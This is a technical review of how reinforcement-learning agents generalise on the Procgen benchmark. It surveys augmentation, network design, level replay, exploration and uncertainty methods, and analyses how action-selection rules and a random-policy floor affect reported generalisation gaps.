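Normally, a Procgen agent starts each episode on a level drawn at random from its training set. In a separate experiment, Cobbe and colleagues put the levels in a fixed order, using easy mode so that the agents would make progress. Every episode began on the first level, the agent moved to the next level each time it completed one, and any failure ended the episode. Atari games and the original *Super Mario Bros.* work in roughly this way. The sequence could go on indefinitely, but agents rarely got past the twentieth level in any game.

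Cobbe and colleagues tested the agents on random sequences of levels, keeping everything else the same. In most games, the agents had become competent at the first several levels of the training sequence, and their rising scores looked like ordinary learning. The test showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general, and the researchers call the apparent progress an illusion.

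This result is explained by how few levels the agents had to learn from. The algorithm was not weak, since the same PPO implementation achieved competitive scores on Atari games. The agents met about twenty levels at most, and they met the early ones far more often, because every episode included the first level and few reached the later ones. CoinRun agents had overfitted badly even with 100 levels in equal rotation. The fixed order also strongly rewards perfecting a routine for the opening levels, since an agent must get through all of them to see anything new.

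The agents may have memorised a sequence of button presses, which would work because Procgen's rules are deterministic, or what to do in each place, but the experiment does not show which. Sticky actions would have disrupted only a memorised sequence.

When a game has a single sequence of levels, an agent is scored on the levels it trained on, so the score does not show whether it has learned to jump over pits or memorised where they are. Reaching a later level does not show this either, because the agent may have memorised that level too. Telling the two apart requires a test on levels the agent did not train on, like the one Justesen and colleagues ran in *Zelda*.

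This does not prove that high-scoring Atari agents have only memorised their games. Cobbe and colleagues say that their setup only approximates Atari training, and Atari games differ in how much they depend on levels. For example, *Pong* has only one screen, so an agent that plays it well has learned what the game requires. Memorisation is a greater concern in games that lead the player through a series of different places.

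### Layout and appearance change together

A new seed changes a Procgen level's layout and artwork at once, a kind of design Kirk and colleagues object to. The generalisation gap therefore cannot show why an agent fails on a new Heist level. The agent may have misread a key against an unfamiliar floor, or it may have recognised everything and gone for the wrong key.

Ko and Ok modified the games to separate the two changes. Their agents trained on 200 easy levels with a single background. The researchers then tested them on the same levels with new backgrounds, and on new levels with the old background. These are the average raw returns of plain PPO agents in six of the eleven games they report:

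| Game | Training levels | Same levels, new backgrounds | New levels, same background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climber | 12.31 | 1.82 | 11.14 |
| Chaser | 5.49 | 0.91 | 4.54 |
| CoinRun | 9.61 | 5.42 | 8.64 |
| Maze | 9.75 | 6.52 | 6.80 |
| Heist | 8.82 | 4.79 | 4.07 |
| Plunder | 7.15 | 6.87 | 5.99 |

New backgrounds hurt performance more than new levels did in nine of the eleven games, all except Heist and Plunder. In Climber, agents coped well with new levels, but a new background reduced their return to about that of a blind policy, even on levels they had trained on. In Plunder, new backgrounds made little difference. However, these agents had trained with only one background, so nothing in their training taught them that backgrounds vary. The standard protocol mixes backgrounds from the start, so these results do not show how much of its generalisation gap comes from new backgrounds and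 how much from new levels.

Ko and Ok also trained agents with the ordinary mix of backgrounds in Climber, Jumper and Ninja, and there the order was reversed. The Climber agents averaged 8.50 on their training levels, 6.92 on the same levels with backgrounds of an unfamiliar type, and 5.45 on new levels. Layout alone does not explain the low score on new levels, because agents trained on the same number of levels with a single background scored 11.14 on new levels with that background, about twice as much. The single-background version also fixes the colour of the character and the walls, so the comparison covers artwork in general. In Climber, varied artwork seems to make the game harder to learn and the layouts harder to generalise from. If the two changes interact like this, the gap they cause cannot be cleanly divided into a visual part and a layout part.

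Procgen has a few switches that would help with such experiments. They replace the backgrounds with plain black, limit a game to one visual theme, or turn its objects into plain coloured rectangles. C-Procgen exposes more than 200 settings, such as the number of lanes in Leaper or the character's speed, and runs only about 10% slower than Procgen. It has no standard test, however, and Tan and colleagues warn that studies with different settings will be hard to compare.

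It matters whether an agent fails because of new backgrounds or new levels, because a remedy for one can make the other worse. Ko and Ok trained agents in seven games with a single background, then added a short final phase that taught them to respond to randomly recoloured images as they had to the originals. The agents' return, divided by that of plain PPO in each game and then averaged, was 2.11 on new backgrounds but 0.87 on new levels.

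## Methods that narrow the Procgen gap, and the role of uncertainty

Recolouring the images can make agents worse on new levels, so anyone who uses data augmentation on Procgen has to find out which alteration suits each game. Even games that look similar, such as Ninja and Jumper, can need different alterations. In *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) found that agents did best with random colour changes in Ninja and with a random convolution, which passes each image through a layer of random filters, in Jumper. The researchers therefore automated the choice. Others have changed the network or the order in which agents practise levels, and some have studied what an agent should do when it misjudges a new level.

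### Augmentation chosen during training

Raileanu and colleagues first corrected how PPO uses altered images. In the method of Laskin and colleagues, the ratio in PPO's update divides an action's current probability on the altered image by its old probability on the original. Suppose a network gives jumping a probability of 0.5 on the original image and 0.1 on a grey copy. The ratio is then 0.2 before any learning, and PPO treats the difference as a change of policy. Igl and colleagues had traced part of dropout's harm to the same ratio.

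The repaired version, DrAC, computes PPO's objective on the original images only and uses the altered ones in a penalty:

$$J_{\text{DrAC}} = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha_r\,(G_\pi + G_V).$$

$G_\pi$ measures how far the action probabilities for the altered image diverge from those for the original. $G_V$ is the squared difference between the two value estimates. The value of an observation is the discounted return the agent can expect from that point. The weight $\alpha_r$ sets the strength of the penalty. When images were turned grey or passed through random convolutions, agents trained with the unrepaired method scored far below plain PPO in Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, while DrAC matched or beat plain PPO.

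Choosing among eight alterations is a bandit problem, like finding the best of several slot machines when every try costs money. Before update $t$, the full method, UCB-DrAC, picks the alteration

$$f_t = \arg\max_f \left[ Q_t(f) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(f)}} \right].$$

Here $Q_t(f)$ is the average training return after recent updates with alteration $f$, and $N_t(f)$ is the number of times the method has used it. The second term favours alterations the method has rarely tried. The average covers only recent updates because the agent keeps improving, and an alteration tried only at the start would otherwise look worse than it is.

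UCB-DrAC settled on colour changes in Ninja and cropping in Dodgeball, which were also the best alterations for those games when the researchers tested each one separately. Relative to PPO in each game, UCB-DrAC raised the average return by 19% on training levels and by 40% on new ones. Using cropping in every game raised the return on new levels by 33%, while choosing an alteration at random for each update raised it by 3%. UCB-DrAC's 7-point lead over cropping is small given the standard deviations across runs, which are 8 points for UCB-DrAC and 11 for cropping. Its main benefit is that researchers don't have to test eight alterations separately in every new game.

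### Separate networks for policy and value

PPO agents that learn from images usually use one network to output both the action probabilities and the value estimate. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that sharing the network causes overfitting, because predicting the value requires information that choosing an action doesn't.

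Their example is a pair of Ninja levels that open with the same arrangement of bombs and platform. In both, the character should go right. One level has a black background and takes a PPO agent 24 steps, while the other has a blue background and takes 50. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, and the discount is 0.999 per step, so the opening observation has a value of about $10 \times 0.999^{24} = 9.76$ in the short level and $10 \times 0.999^{50} = 9.51$ in the long one. Because the screen doesn't show how far away the goal is, a network can predict both values accurately only by recognising the level, which the background makes easy. Black backgrounds don't make levels short, so the association is useless in new levels. But the value and policy outputs share features, so the choice of action may come to depend on the background as well.

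Raileanu and Fergus looked for signs of this in a trained agent. As a character advances through a Ninja level, the true value rises almost in a straight line. The value estimates of a PPO agent trained on 200 levels followed that line, even though similar-looking images occur at different distances from the goal. An agent trained on 10,000 levels generalised better, and its estimates did not show this linear trend. They also found that agents trained on more levels had larger value errors and higher test scores. That correlation is weaker evidence, because training on more levels would make values harder to memorise and improve generalisation even if sharing did no harm.

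Training separate policy and value networks isn't enough, because the policy's own learning signal is sparse and noisy, and the policy network hardly learns without the value task to help shape its features. The researchers' first method, DAAC, uses a separate network to predict the value and trains the policy network to predict the advantage of each action instead. The advantage is the extra return from taking that action rather than following the current policy. Going right is about equally advantageous in the long and short Ninja levels, so predicting the advantage depends less on recognising the level than predicting the value does.

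IDAAC adds a second network that predicts which of two observations from the same episode came first, using the policy network's features for each. Training pushes the policy network towards features that make this prediction impossible, because features that reveal the order also reveal how much of the level remains.

DAAC raised the average return on new levels to 162% of PPO's and IDAAC to 164%, with standard deviations of about 6 points, so the guessing network that IDAAC adds made almost no difference on Procgen. Separating the networks did help, since agents did worse when a single network predicted both value and advantage. They also did worse when the policy had its own network but predicted the value instead of the advantage. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage helps.

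### Choosing which levels to practise

Standard training gives all 200 levels the same chance of coming up next. *Prioritized Level Replay* (PLR; Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) instead favours levels from which the agent still has something to learn. After each episode, PLR scores the level by the average size of the errors in the agent's value estimates. These errors are small on levels that the agent always fails or always completes, because it learns what reward to expect. They are largest on levels that it completes only some of the time.

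PLR ranks the levels by score and picks level $l$ with probability

$$P(l) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{(1/\mathrm{rank}_l)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_k (1/\mathrm{rank}_k)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,P_C(l),$$

where $P_C$ grows with the time since the agent last played the level. On Procgen, Jiang and colleagues set both $\beta$ and $\rho$ to 0.1. The exponent is then 10, and since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, the first term makes the top-ranked level about a thousand times as likely as the next one. Once the agent has seen every level, it plays the top one in roughly nine episodes out of ten until that level's score drops. The remaining episodes go mostly to neglected levels, which keeps their scores up to date. PLR improved on random selection only when it used both terms.

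The average test return was 28% higher than with random selection, and the improvement was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. In the same experiments, UCB-DrAC gained 30%, and the two methods together gained 76%. About 50 of those 76 points come from two games, Dodgeball, where the combination scored 10.3 against PPO's 1.7, and BigFish, where it scored 14.3 against 3.7. These games have a large effect because the average is taken over ratios to PPO's score, which can be very high when PPO scores close to zero.

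### Scores game by game

Raileanu and Fergus tested these methods under the same protocol, using easy mode, 200 training levels and 25 million steps. The table gives raw returns averaged over ten runs. "New" means the full distribution of levels.

| Game | PPO, training | PPO, new | UCB-DrAC, training | UCB-DrAC, new | IDAAC, training | IDAAC, new | PLR, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 12.8 | 9.2 | 21.8 | 18.5 | 10.9 |
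| StarPilot | 29.0 | 24.9 | 33.1 | 30.0 | 38.6 | 37.0 | 27.9 |
| FruitBot | 28.8 | 26.2 | 29.3 | 27.6 | 29.1 | 27.9 | 28.0 |
| BossFight | 8.0 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 7.8 | 10.4 | 9.8 | 8.9 |
| Ninja | 7.3 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 8.9 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Plunder | 6.1 | 5.2 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 24.6 | 23.3 | 8.7 |
| CaveFlyer | 6.7 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| CoinRun | 9.4 | 8.6 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
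| Jumper | 8.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 6.2 | 8.7 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Chaser | 4.1 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Climber | 6.9 | 5.6 | 8.6 | 6.3 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Leaper | 5.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Miner | 11.7 | 8.4 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 11.5 | 9.5 | 9.6 |

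The table leaves out PLR's training scores because they don't allow a fair comparison. In StarPilot, for example, the published training score is 2.6 and the test score is 27.9, probably because the training average covers the levels PLR replays, which are the ones that are difficult for the agent.

IDAAC scores higher than PPO on new levels in 15 of the 16 games, although in Maze only by 0.1. Its gap is smaller than PPO's in nine games, the same in three and larger in four. Changes in the gap can be a poor guide to changes in the test score. In Plunder, IDAAC more than quadruples the test score while the gap widens from 0.9 to 1.3. In Maze, the gap shrinks from 3.6 to 0.8 almost entirely because the training score falls from 9.1 to 6.4.

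The room for improvement varies by game. IDAAC's normalised test scores are 0.88 in CoinRun, 0.70 in Miner, 0.59 in Climber, 0.45 in BigFish and 0 in Heist. In Heist, IDAAC does no better on new levels than a blind policy, and PPO does worse. UCB-DrAC combined with PLR scored 4.9 in Heist, or 0.22 after normalisation, and 7.2 in Maze.

### Wider and restructured networks

Widening IMPALA-CNN improved test scores in the original Procgen experiments. Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, combined extra width with stacked frames and three-dimensional convolutions, whose filters slide across successive frames as well as across the image, so they can respond to movement. Cobbe and colleagues found that stacking frames made little difference, so the benefit of stacking here may depend on filters that can use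 the extra frames.

These changes reduced the optimality gap from 0.58 to 0.36, with the same training settings for every game. The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target score, here a normalised return of 1. It differs from the gap between training and test levels, and an agent can reduce it just by learning the game better. Still, a shortfall of 0.36 means that even a method on a par with the best of 2024 missed more than a third of the available score.

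*Impoola* (2025) adds average pooling between the convolutional layers and the fully connected layer of the IMPALA-CNN, reducing each feature map to a single number. For a 64 × 64 image, the standard network produces 32 feature maps of 8 × 8 values, so a fully connected layer of 256 units needs $32 \times 64 \times 256 = 524{,}288$ weights, most of the network's total. With pooling, the layer needs only 8,192. Averaging also discards where in the image a feature occurred, which presumably makes it harder for the agent to memorise a level by its exact arrangement.

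Pooling saves more weights as images get larger. At 112 × 112 pixels, the standard layer would need about 1.6 million weights, while the pooled layer would still need 8,192. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) compares the two networks on versions of all sixteen games at resolutions from 48 × 48 to 112 × 112, and links higher resolution to better generalisation.

Recent studies use the 200 training levels in different ways, which makes their results harder to compare with those in the table. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) keeps easy mode but removes the training levels from the test. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) gives its agents a million recorded steps per game, a mixture of random, middling and expert play. The agents use these recordings to learn a model of the game, then practise in that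 model. Because they never gather their own training data, their scores measure something different from PPO's.

### The NeurIPS 2020 competition

The competition tested whether methods would still work on games their designers had never seen. According to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, 545 people registered and ten teams reached the final. The finalists submitted training code, which the organisers ran on Procgen's sixteen games and four hidden ones. Each agent had 8 million steps, about a third of the usual number for easy mode, and two hours on one graphics processor. On the generalisation track, agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played 1,000 random ones. On the sample-efficiency track, training levels were unlimited. The final score was the mean normalised return over all twenty games, in the best of three trials.

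| Entry | Rank for generalisation | Score with 200 levels | Score with unlimited levels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | 1 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| MSRL | 2 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Joao Schapke | 8 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| three_thirds | 10 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Organisers' PPO | – | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

With 200 training levels, TRI scored three times as high as the organisers' PPO agent. The restriction to 200 levels lowered TRI's score by 0.16 points and the PPO agent's by 0.17, so most of TRI's advantage came from learning more in 8 million steps. These differences are approximate because teams could enter different code on the two tracks. Schapke's entry came second for sample efficiency but only eighth for generalisation, so an agent that learns quickly from unlimited levels does not necessarily do well with few.

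TRI used Phasic Policy Gradient, an extension of PPO that partly separates policy and value training into alternating phases, in line with Raileanu and Fergus's approach. It also randomly shifted the images and rescaled the rewards. MSRL kept plain PPO, added an L2 penalty and thoroughly tuned the training settings, including network size. Data augmentation did not help its agents. Tuning alone can thus make PPO a far stronger baseline than the one usually used, so a new method that beats untuned PPO may owe some of its lead to better settings. Another entrant gained most from doubling the width of IMPALA-CNN. Average pooling before the fully connected layer also helped that entrant, several years before *Impoola*.

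A team called Gamma found that agents that always took the most probable action sometimes got stuck, because the action left the scene unchanged and they kept repeating it. Sampling from the policy's probabilities freed them but also led to needless deaths. As a compromise, the team sharpened the probabilities before sampling, which raised the scores in every game. Keshari examines how this choice of action rule affects the measured gap.

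### Why a visible game can still be uncertain

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, explain why getting stuck is not limited to a few agents. They turned a standard image-labelling task into a game. In each episode, the agent sees one picture of a piece of clothing and must choose its category from ten options. A correct guess ends the episode with no penalty. After a wrong guess, the agent loses 1 point and guesses again with the same picture, up to 20 guesses in total.

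Researchers trained a deep Q-network to label pictures, using a training set of 10,000. When the right label is certain, the best policy is to give it, and this works on the training pictures. On a new picture, the network sometimes gives the wrong label, and because the picture doesn't change, it repeats that label until the episode ends. The researchers compared this network with an agent that guesses at random after a first mistake and another that rules out each wrong label and tries the next most likely. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the original network did worst on new ones.

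As an invented example, suppose the agent sees a new picture and assigns probabilities of 60% to "boot", 30% to "sneaker" and 10% to "sandal", and that these probabilities are accurate. Always answering "boot" gives an expected return of $0.4 \times (-20) = -8$. Trying the labels in order of likelihood gives $0.3 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times (-2) = -0.5$.

Trying labels in turn requires memory. An agent without memory sees the same picture each time and can only vary its answer by guessing at random. If it gives label $y$ with probability $\pi_y$, and $y$ is correct, it makes $(1-\pi_y)/\pi_y$ wrong guesses on average, ignoring the time limit. With beliefs $p_y$, the expected number of mistakes is

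$$\sum_y p_y\,\frac{1-\pi_y}{\pi_y} = \sum_y \frac{p_y}{\pi_y} - 1.$$

Since the probabilities $\pi_y$ must add up to 1, the sum is smallest when $\pi_y$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_y}$. In the example, the agent should guess "boot" 47% of the time, "sneaker" 33% and "sandal" 19%, for an expected return of about −1.7. It guesses "boot" less often than it believes "boot" to be correct, because it has to keep trying the other labels in case "boot" is wrong. If the game allowed only one guess, as ordinary classification does, the best policy would be to guess "boot" every time.

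Ghosh and colleagues generalise from this. A limited set of training levels is consistent with many possible rules for how unseen levels work, and the agent can't see which one is true at test time. It must therefore act without some of the relevant facts, which makes the game partially observable for the agent even when the image shows the whole latent state. They call this problem an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). They prove that a policy's expected return in this problem equals its expected return at test time, provided the agent starts with suitable beliefs about which rules are likely.

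Partially observable problems generally call for memory or some randomness, and standard training encourages neither once the agent has mastered its training levels. The best policy under uncertainty may even choose an action that a fully informed agent would never take. Suppose one action earns 1 point if rule A holds and loses 2 if rule B holds, and a second action does the reverse. If the rules are equally likely, each action loses half a point on average, so doing nothing, which scores zero, is the best choice. An agent that knew the rule would instead take the action that earns 1 point.

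This may be one reason added randomness helped more than the other techniques in CoinRun. But Ghosh and colleagues also prove that indiscriminate randomness can fail badly, because the right amount depends on how unsure the agent is. An agent should walk straight to the exit in a maze like those it has practised, and wander only in an unfamiliar one.

Their method, LEEP, approximates this with four PPO policies. Each trains on its own random subset of the 200 levels, so the policies tend to agree on familiar scenes and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, rescaled so that the total is 1. If one policy assigns 90% probability to left and another assigns 90% to right, the combined policy goes each way about half the time. A training penalty keeps the four policies close to the combined one.

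LEEP clearly beat PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish. Ghosh and colleagues chose these four games because others had found large gaps in them, so the results don't show what happens in a typical Procgen game. In a further test with only 50 Maze levels, PPO's return on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of its untrained, random policy, while LEEP avoided the decline. An ensemble without LEEP's penalty also improved on PPO, but by less.

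### Exploring in training and at test time

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that agents should explore more during training, even after they have found a good solution. In their first example, which uses no images, an agent learns a table of values for a 5 × 5 grid. During training it starts in one corner, with the goal in an adjacent corner, and at test time it starts in a third corner. An agent that explores by occasional random moves soon learns the direct route and rarely visits the rest of the grid, so it often fails from the new starting point. An agent that seeks out actions it has seldom tried learns the whole grid and reliably succeeds.

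A small error can put a Procgen agent in a position it hardly ever reached in training. To prepare agents for this, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu propose EDE, which trains several copies of a deep Q-network's output layers. Each copy predicts a range of possible returns for every action. If two copies both predict that an action will return either 2 or 8, their predictions match but the outcome varies, perhaps because identical-looking levels have different lengths, and more practice won't change that. If one copy predicts 5 and the other 9, at least one of them is wrong, and trying the action would help. EDE therefore explores actions for which the copies' predictions differ. The researchers report that it was the first method to match the best results on Procgen by learning action values without a separate policy or a model of the game. Earlier methods of that kind had generalised poorly.

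ExpGen, from *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023), trains an ensemble of policies to pursue reward and a separate policy to explore without regard to reward. At test time, the agent takes an action if the ensemble agrees on it, and otherwise takes an exploratory step. The paper finds that exploratory behaviour carries over well to new levels, and suggests that a policy trained without the reward has less to memorise about where the reward was. With 200 training levels, ExpGen solved 83% of new levels in Maze and 74% in Heist. Both games give a reward of 10 for success and nothing otherwise, so IDAAC's scores correspond to success rates of 56% and 35%. ExpGen needs more computation because it trains several policies.

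Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, point out that the agent in the grid example could have visited the test position during training, so a policy that memorised every square would pass the test. In Procgen, almost every new level contains scenes that the agent could not find by exploring the training levels. They argue that exploration can help even then, and illustrate this with a cross-shaped grid whose goal is at the centre. Each of four training tasks starts the agent at the end of a different arm and has its own background colour. An agent that only takes the direct routes can choose its direction from the colour alone. If it also explores the other arms, it sees every colour paired with every direction, so colour no longer predicts which way to go.

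Explore-Go, the method of Weltevrede and colleagues, begins each episode with a random number of exploring steps, after which the PPO agent takes over and starts learning. In the coloured grid, it did significantly better than PPO on new colours. On Procgen, with up to 200 exploring steps per episode and five runs per game, test scores did not differ significantly from PPO's in 11 of the 16 games. They looked somewhat better in BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot, and somewhat worse in Chaser and Ninja. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploring policy was too weak to reach interesting places. In the three games with better scores, the scene changes even if the player hardly moves. The exploring steps also used up part of the training budget without teaching the main agent anything.

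### Misreading the scene and failing to recover

Some of the gap is visual. Raileanu and colleagues replaced the backgrounds in training levels with ones from other Procgen games, kept everything relevant to the task the same, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. The average change was 0.25 for PPO and 0.16 for UCB-DrAC, where 0 means no change. In Climber, agents that Ko and Ok trained with a single background lost most of their return when only the background changed. Uncertainty about the layout can't explain this drop, because the agents had trained on the same layouts.

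Agents also fail to generalise in some environments with no visual distractions, such as RandomMazes, and in some without images, such as the 5 × 5 grid of Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu.

The guessing game shows why there may be no fixed percentage of the gap that each cause accounts for. Its agent fails because it misreads a picture and then repeats the mistake. Suppose better vision changed its beliefs from 60%, 30% and 10% to 80%, 15% and 5%. The expected return would rise from −8 to −4 for the agent that repeats itself, but only from −0.5 to −0.25 for an agent that tries labels in turn. The share of the gap that counts as visual therefore depends on how well the agent recovers from mistakes.

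Exploration also helps only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. In Maze, a wrong turn usually only wastes time. ExpGen's exploring steps helped a lot there, while IDAAC, which works on the network's features, added 0.1 points to PPO's score. In BigFish, touching a larger fish ends the episode, which leaves little room for trial and error, and IDAAC raised the test score from 3.7 to 18.5. On this evidence, exploration is more promising for Maze and Heist, and better features are more promising for games where the first mistake ends the episode.

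## What a reported Procgen gap measures

Two sets of agents can have almost the same generalisation gap even if one plays new levels far better than a random policy and the other does no better than random. Keshari trained PPO agents on Miner and Heist with the same settings. The Miner agents averaged 7.48 on their training levels and 5.93 on held-out levels, a gap of 1.55. The Heist agents averaged 4.42 and 2.88, a gap of 1.54. A policy that picks actions uniformly at random scores 1.17 on the same held-out Miner levels, about a fifth of the trained agents' score, but 3.15 on the held-out Heist levels, slightly more than the trained agents.

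Keshari calls the random policy's return the random floor, and argues that a gap is hard to interpret without it.

### The experiment

The study covers eight Procgen games in easy mode, with 200 training levels and 8 million time steps, about a third of the usual number. Half the agents used IMPALA-CNN, and half used a variant called FPN (feature pyramid network), which combines features from three depths of the network. There were three runs per network in each game, for a total of 48 agents. Keshari also trained agents for 25 million steps in StarPilot, FruitBot and Heist. Those agents played 256 copies of the game in parallel instead of 16 and updated their policies about 381 times instead of 1,953, so the short and long runs differ in more than training length.

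Each finished agent played its training levels and 100 held-out levels under two action rules: sampling, which draws each action from the policy's probabilities as in training, and greedy play, which always takes the most probable action. Every test consisted of 384 episodes, split over three random draws of levels. The random policy played the same draws with the same test code. The table shows the results after 8 million steps.

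| Game | Random floor, held-out | Sampled, held-out | Greedy, held-out | Sampled gap | Greedy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 | −1.26 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 0.61 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
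| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 | 0.71 |

Whether agents sample their actions or play greedily makes a large difference in some games. In Miner, the same networks score 5.93 with sampling but 0.60 with greedy play, and the greedy score is below the floor in all six runs. In Heist, where completing a level gives a reward of 10, the sampled agents complete about 29% of held-out levels, random play about 32%, and the greedy agents about 5%. But greedy play scores higher in FruitBot in all six runs and in BossFight in five of six, so no single correction converts one kind of score into the other.

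The rule also changes the gap. Greedy play cuts Heist's gap from 1.54 to 0.71, but this is not an improvement, because the greedy agents score worse than chance on both training and held-out levels. They average 1.16 on training levels, where random play scores 3.54, and 0.45 on held-out levels.

### Why greedy play can be worse than chance

The Heist agents' policies had an average entropy of 2.57, using natural logarithms, and the maximum for Procgen's 15 actions is 2.71. A policy that chose evenly among 13 actions would have the same entropy. When the most likely action is barely ahead of the rest, greedy play always chooses it, even though the preference may be arbitrary. The agent may then repeat a useless action indefinitely, like the agent in the clothing game of Ghosh and colleagues, while a random policy would soon choose a different one.

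Another possible cause is that several of Procgen's actions do the same thing. In Miner, three actions move the robot left and three move it right. Suppose an agent gives each rightward action a probability of 15% and "up" 25%. With sampling, it goes right 45% of the time and up 25%, but with greedy play it always goes up.

To find such duplicates, Keshari took 400 situations from each game, tried all 15 actions in each, and compared the images and rewards over five steps. The number of distinct effects ranged from 4 in FruitBot to 11 in StarPilot. Keshari then tested a merged greedy rule, which adds up the probabilities of equivalent actions and picks from the group with the highest total. It chose a different group from ordinary greedy play on 38% of steps in Miner and 73% in Heist. Yet scores fell further, from 0.60 to 0.47 in Miner and from 0.45 to 0.08 in Heist. The average return fell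 in every game except FruitBot.

Split probabilities are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, which makes the arbitrary fixed preference more plausible, though the check does not prove it. The merged rule combines only actions that had the same effect in every sampled situation, so it misses actions that are equivalent only in some places, such as two moves that are both blocked by walls. It may also combine actions that it should keep separate, because Keshari collected the situations by random play, and some actions that looked equivalent there may differ in situations that only a trained agent reaches. This might explain why StarPilot's return fell from 17.89 to 14.70, although that drop could also be chance.

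Duplicate actions also make entropy a poor sign of whether an agent has learned anything. The Miner agents' entropy of 2.09 corresponds to an even choice among eight actions. Merging the actions that are equivalent in each situation reduces it to 0.72, or an even choice between two. Keshari tried treating entropy above 2.0 as a warning that training had not converged. This flagged six of the eight games, but in four of those the sampled agents were clearly above the floor.

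### Heist after longer training

Between 8 million and 25 million steps, the Heist agents' gap grew from 1.54 to 3.94, almost entirely because their return on training levels rose. After 25 million steps, their sampled return was 6.94 on training levels and 3.00 on held-out levels. The held-out return was practically the same as after 8 million steps and still indistinguishable from the floor of 3.15 (95% confidence interval for the difference: −0.73 to 0.44), so the larger gap is not evidence that the agents had become worse at generalising. If they have any advantage over random play on new levels, it is probably at most about 4 percentage points of success.

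Random play has a gap of its own in Heist, since it scores 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out ones. A random policy cannot overfit, so this difference of 0.39 must come from chance or from slightly easier training levels. Subtracting the floor from each return gives

$$(6.94 - 3.54) - (3.00 - 3.15) = 3.55,$$

compared with the reported gap of 3.94. The same correction matters more after 8 million steps, where it removes a quarter of the gap.

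Comparing two networks by their gaps can be misleading. In Heist, IMPALA-CNN had a gap of 4.47 and FPN one of 3.41, a statistically clear difference that seems to favour FPN. But more than a third of that difference came from FPN's lower return on training levels, and both held-out returns were close to the floor, at 2.67 for IMPALA-CNN and 3.34 for FPN.

Agents other than Keshari's also do poorly on Heist. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* reports that a PPO agent under the standard protocol averaged 6.1 on training levels and 2.4 on new ones over ten runs. The levels and test code differ from Keshari's, so the 2.4 score is not directly comparable with Keshari's floor, but it gives no sign that the agent played better than chance. ExpGen's results show, however, that it is possible to generalise from 200 levels of Heist.

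### What published code does

Keshari also examined the released code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven test on held-out levels, and the twelfth, Phasic Policy Gradient, trains on the full distribution. All eleven sample actions when they test PPO and similar agents that learn action probabilities directly. The eleven include UCB-DrAC, IDAAC and PLR, so greedy play probably did not distort those methods' published scores.

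In nine of the eleven, the test code does not explicitly set the rule for choosing actions from the policy. Three of these rely on a default setting, and six reuse the sampling step from training. Only UCB-DrAC and *Impoola* set the rule deliberately. *Impoola* samples for PPO and plays greedily for deep Q-networks, which is reasonable because a Q-network is trained to estimate the values of actions, and its policy is to take the highest-valued one. If the rule is unstated, another researcher may test the same kind of agent greedily and get a very different score without knowing why.

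Six projects, including Procgen's own baseline, report running averages computed during training. Their agents play held-out levels alongside training, without learning from them, and the code averages the most recent episodes. Because the policy keeps changing, each average covers several versions of it. These projects calculate the training score in the same way, so the training and test scores are at least comparable. Keshari did not measure how far the running averages differ from a test of the final network, and does not claim that any published score is wrong. Some papers may also have used unreleased test code.

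### Limits of the floor and the experiment

Beating random play is a low bar, because the blind policy that Cobbe and colleagues use as the zero point of normalised return usually scores higher. In Dodgeball, Keshari's sampled agents score 1.09, clearly above the random floor of 0.47 but below the blind policy's 1.5. In CoinRun, they score 5.72, compared with 3.28 for random play and 5 for the blind policy. An agent can therefore score well above the random floor while making little use of the image. But the random floor takes only minutes to measure and needs no training, so any researcher can measure it on the exact test levels.

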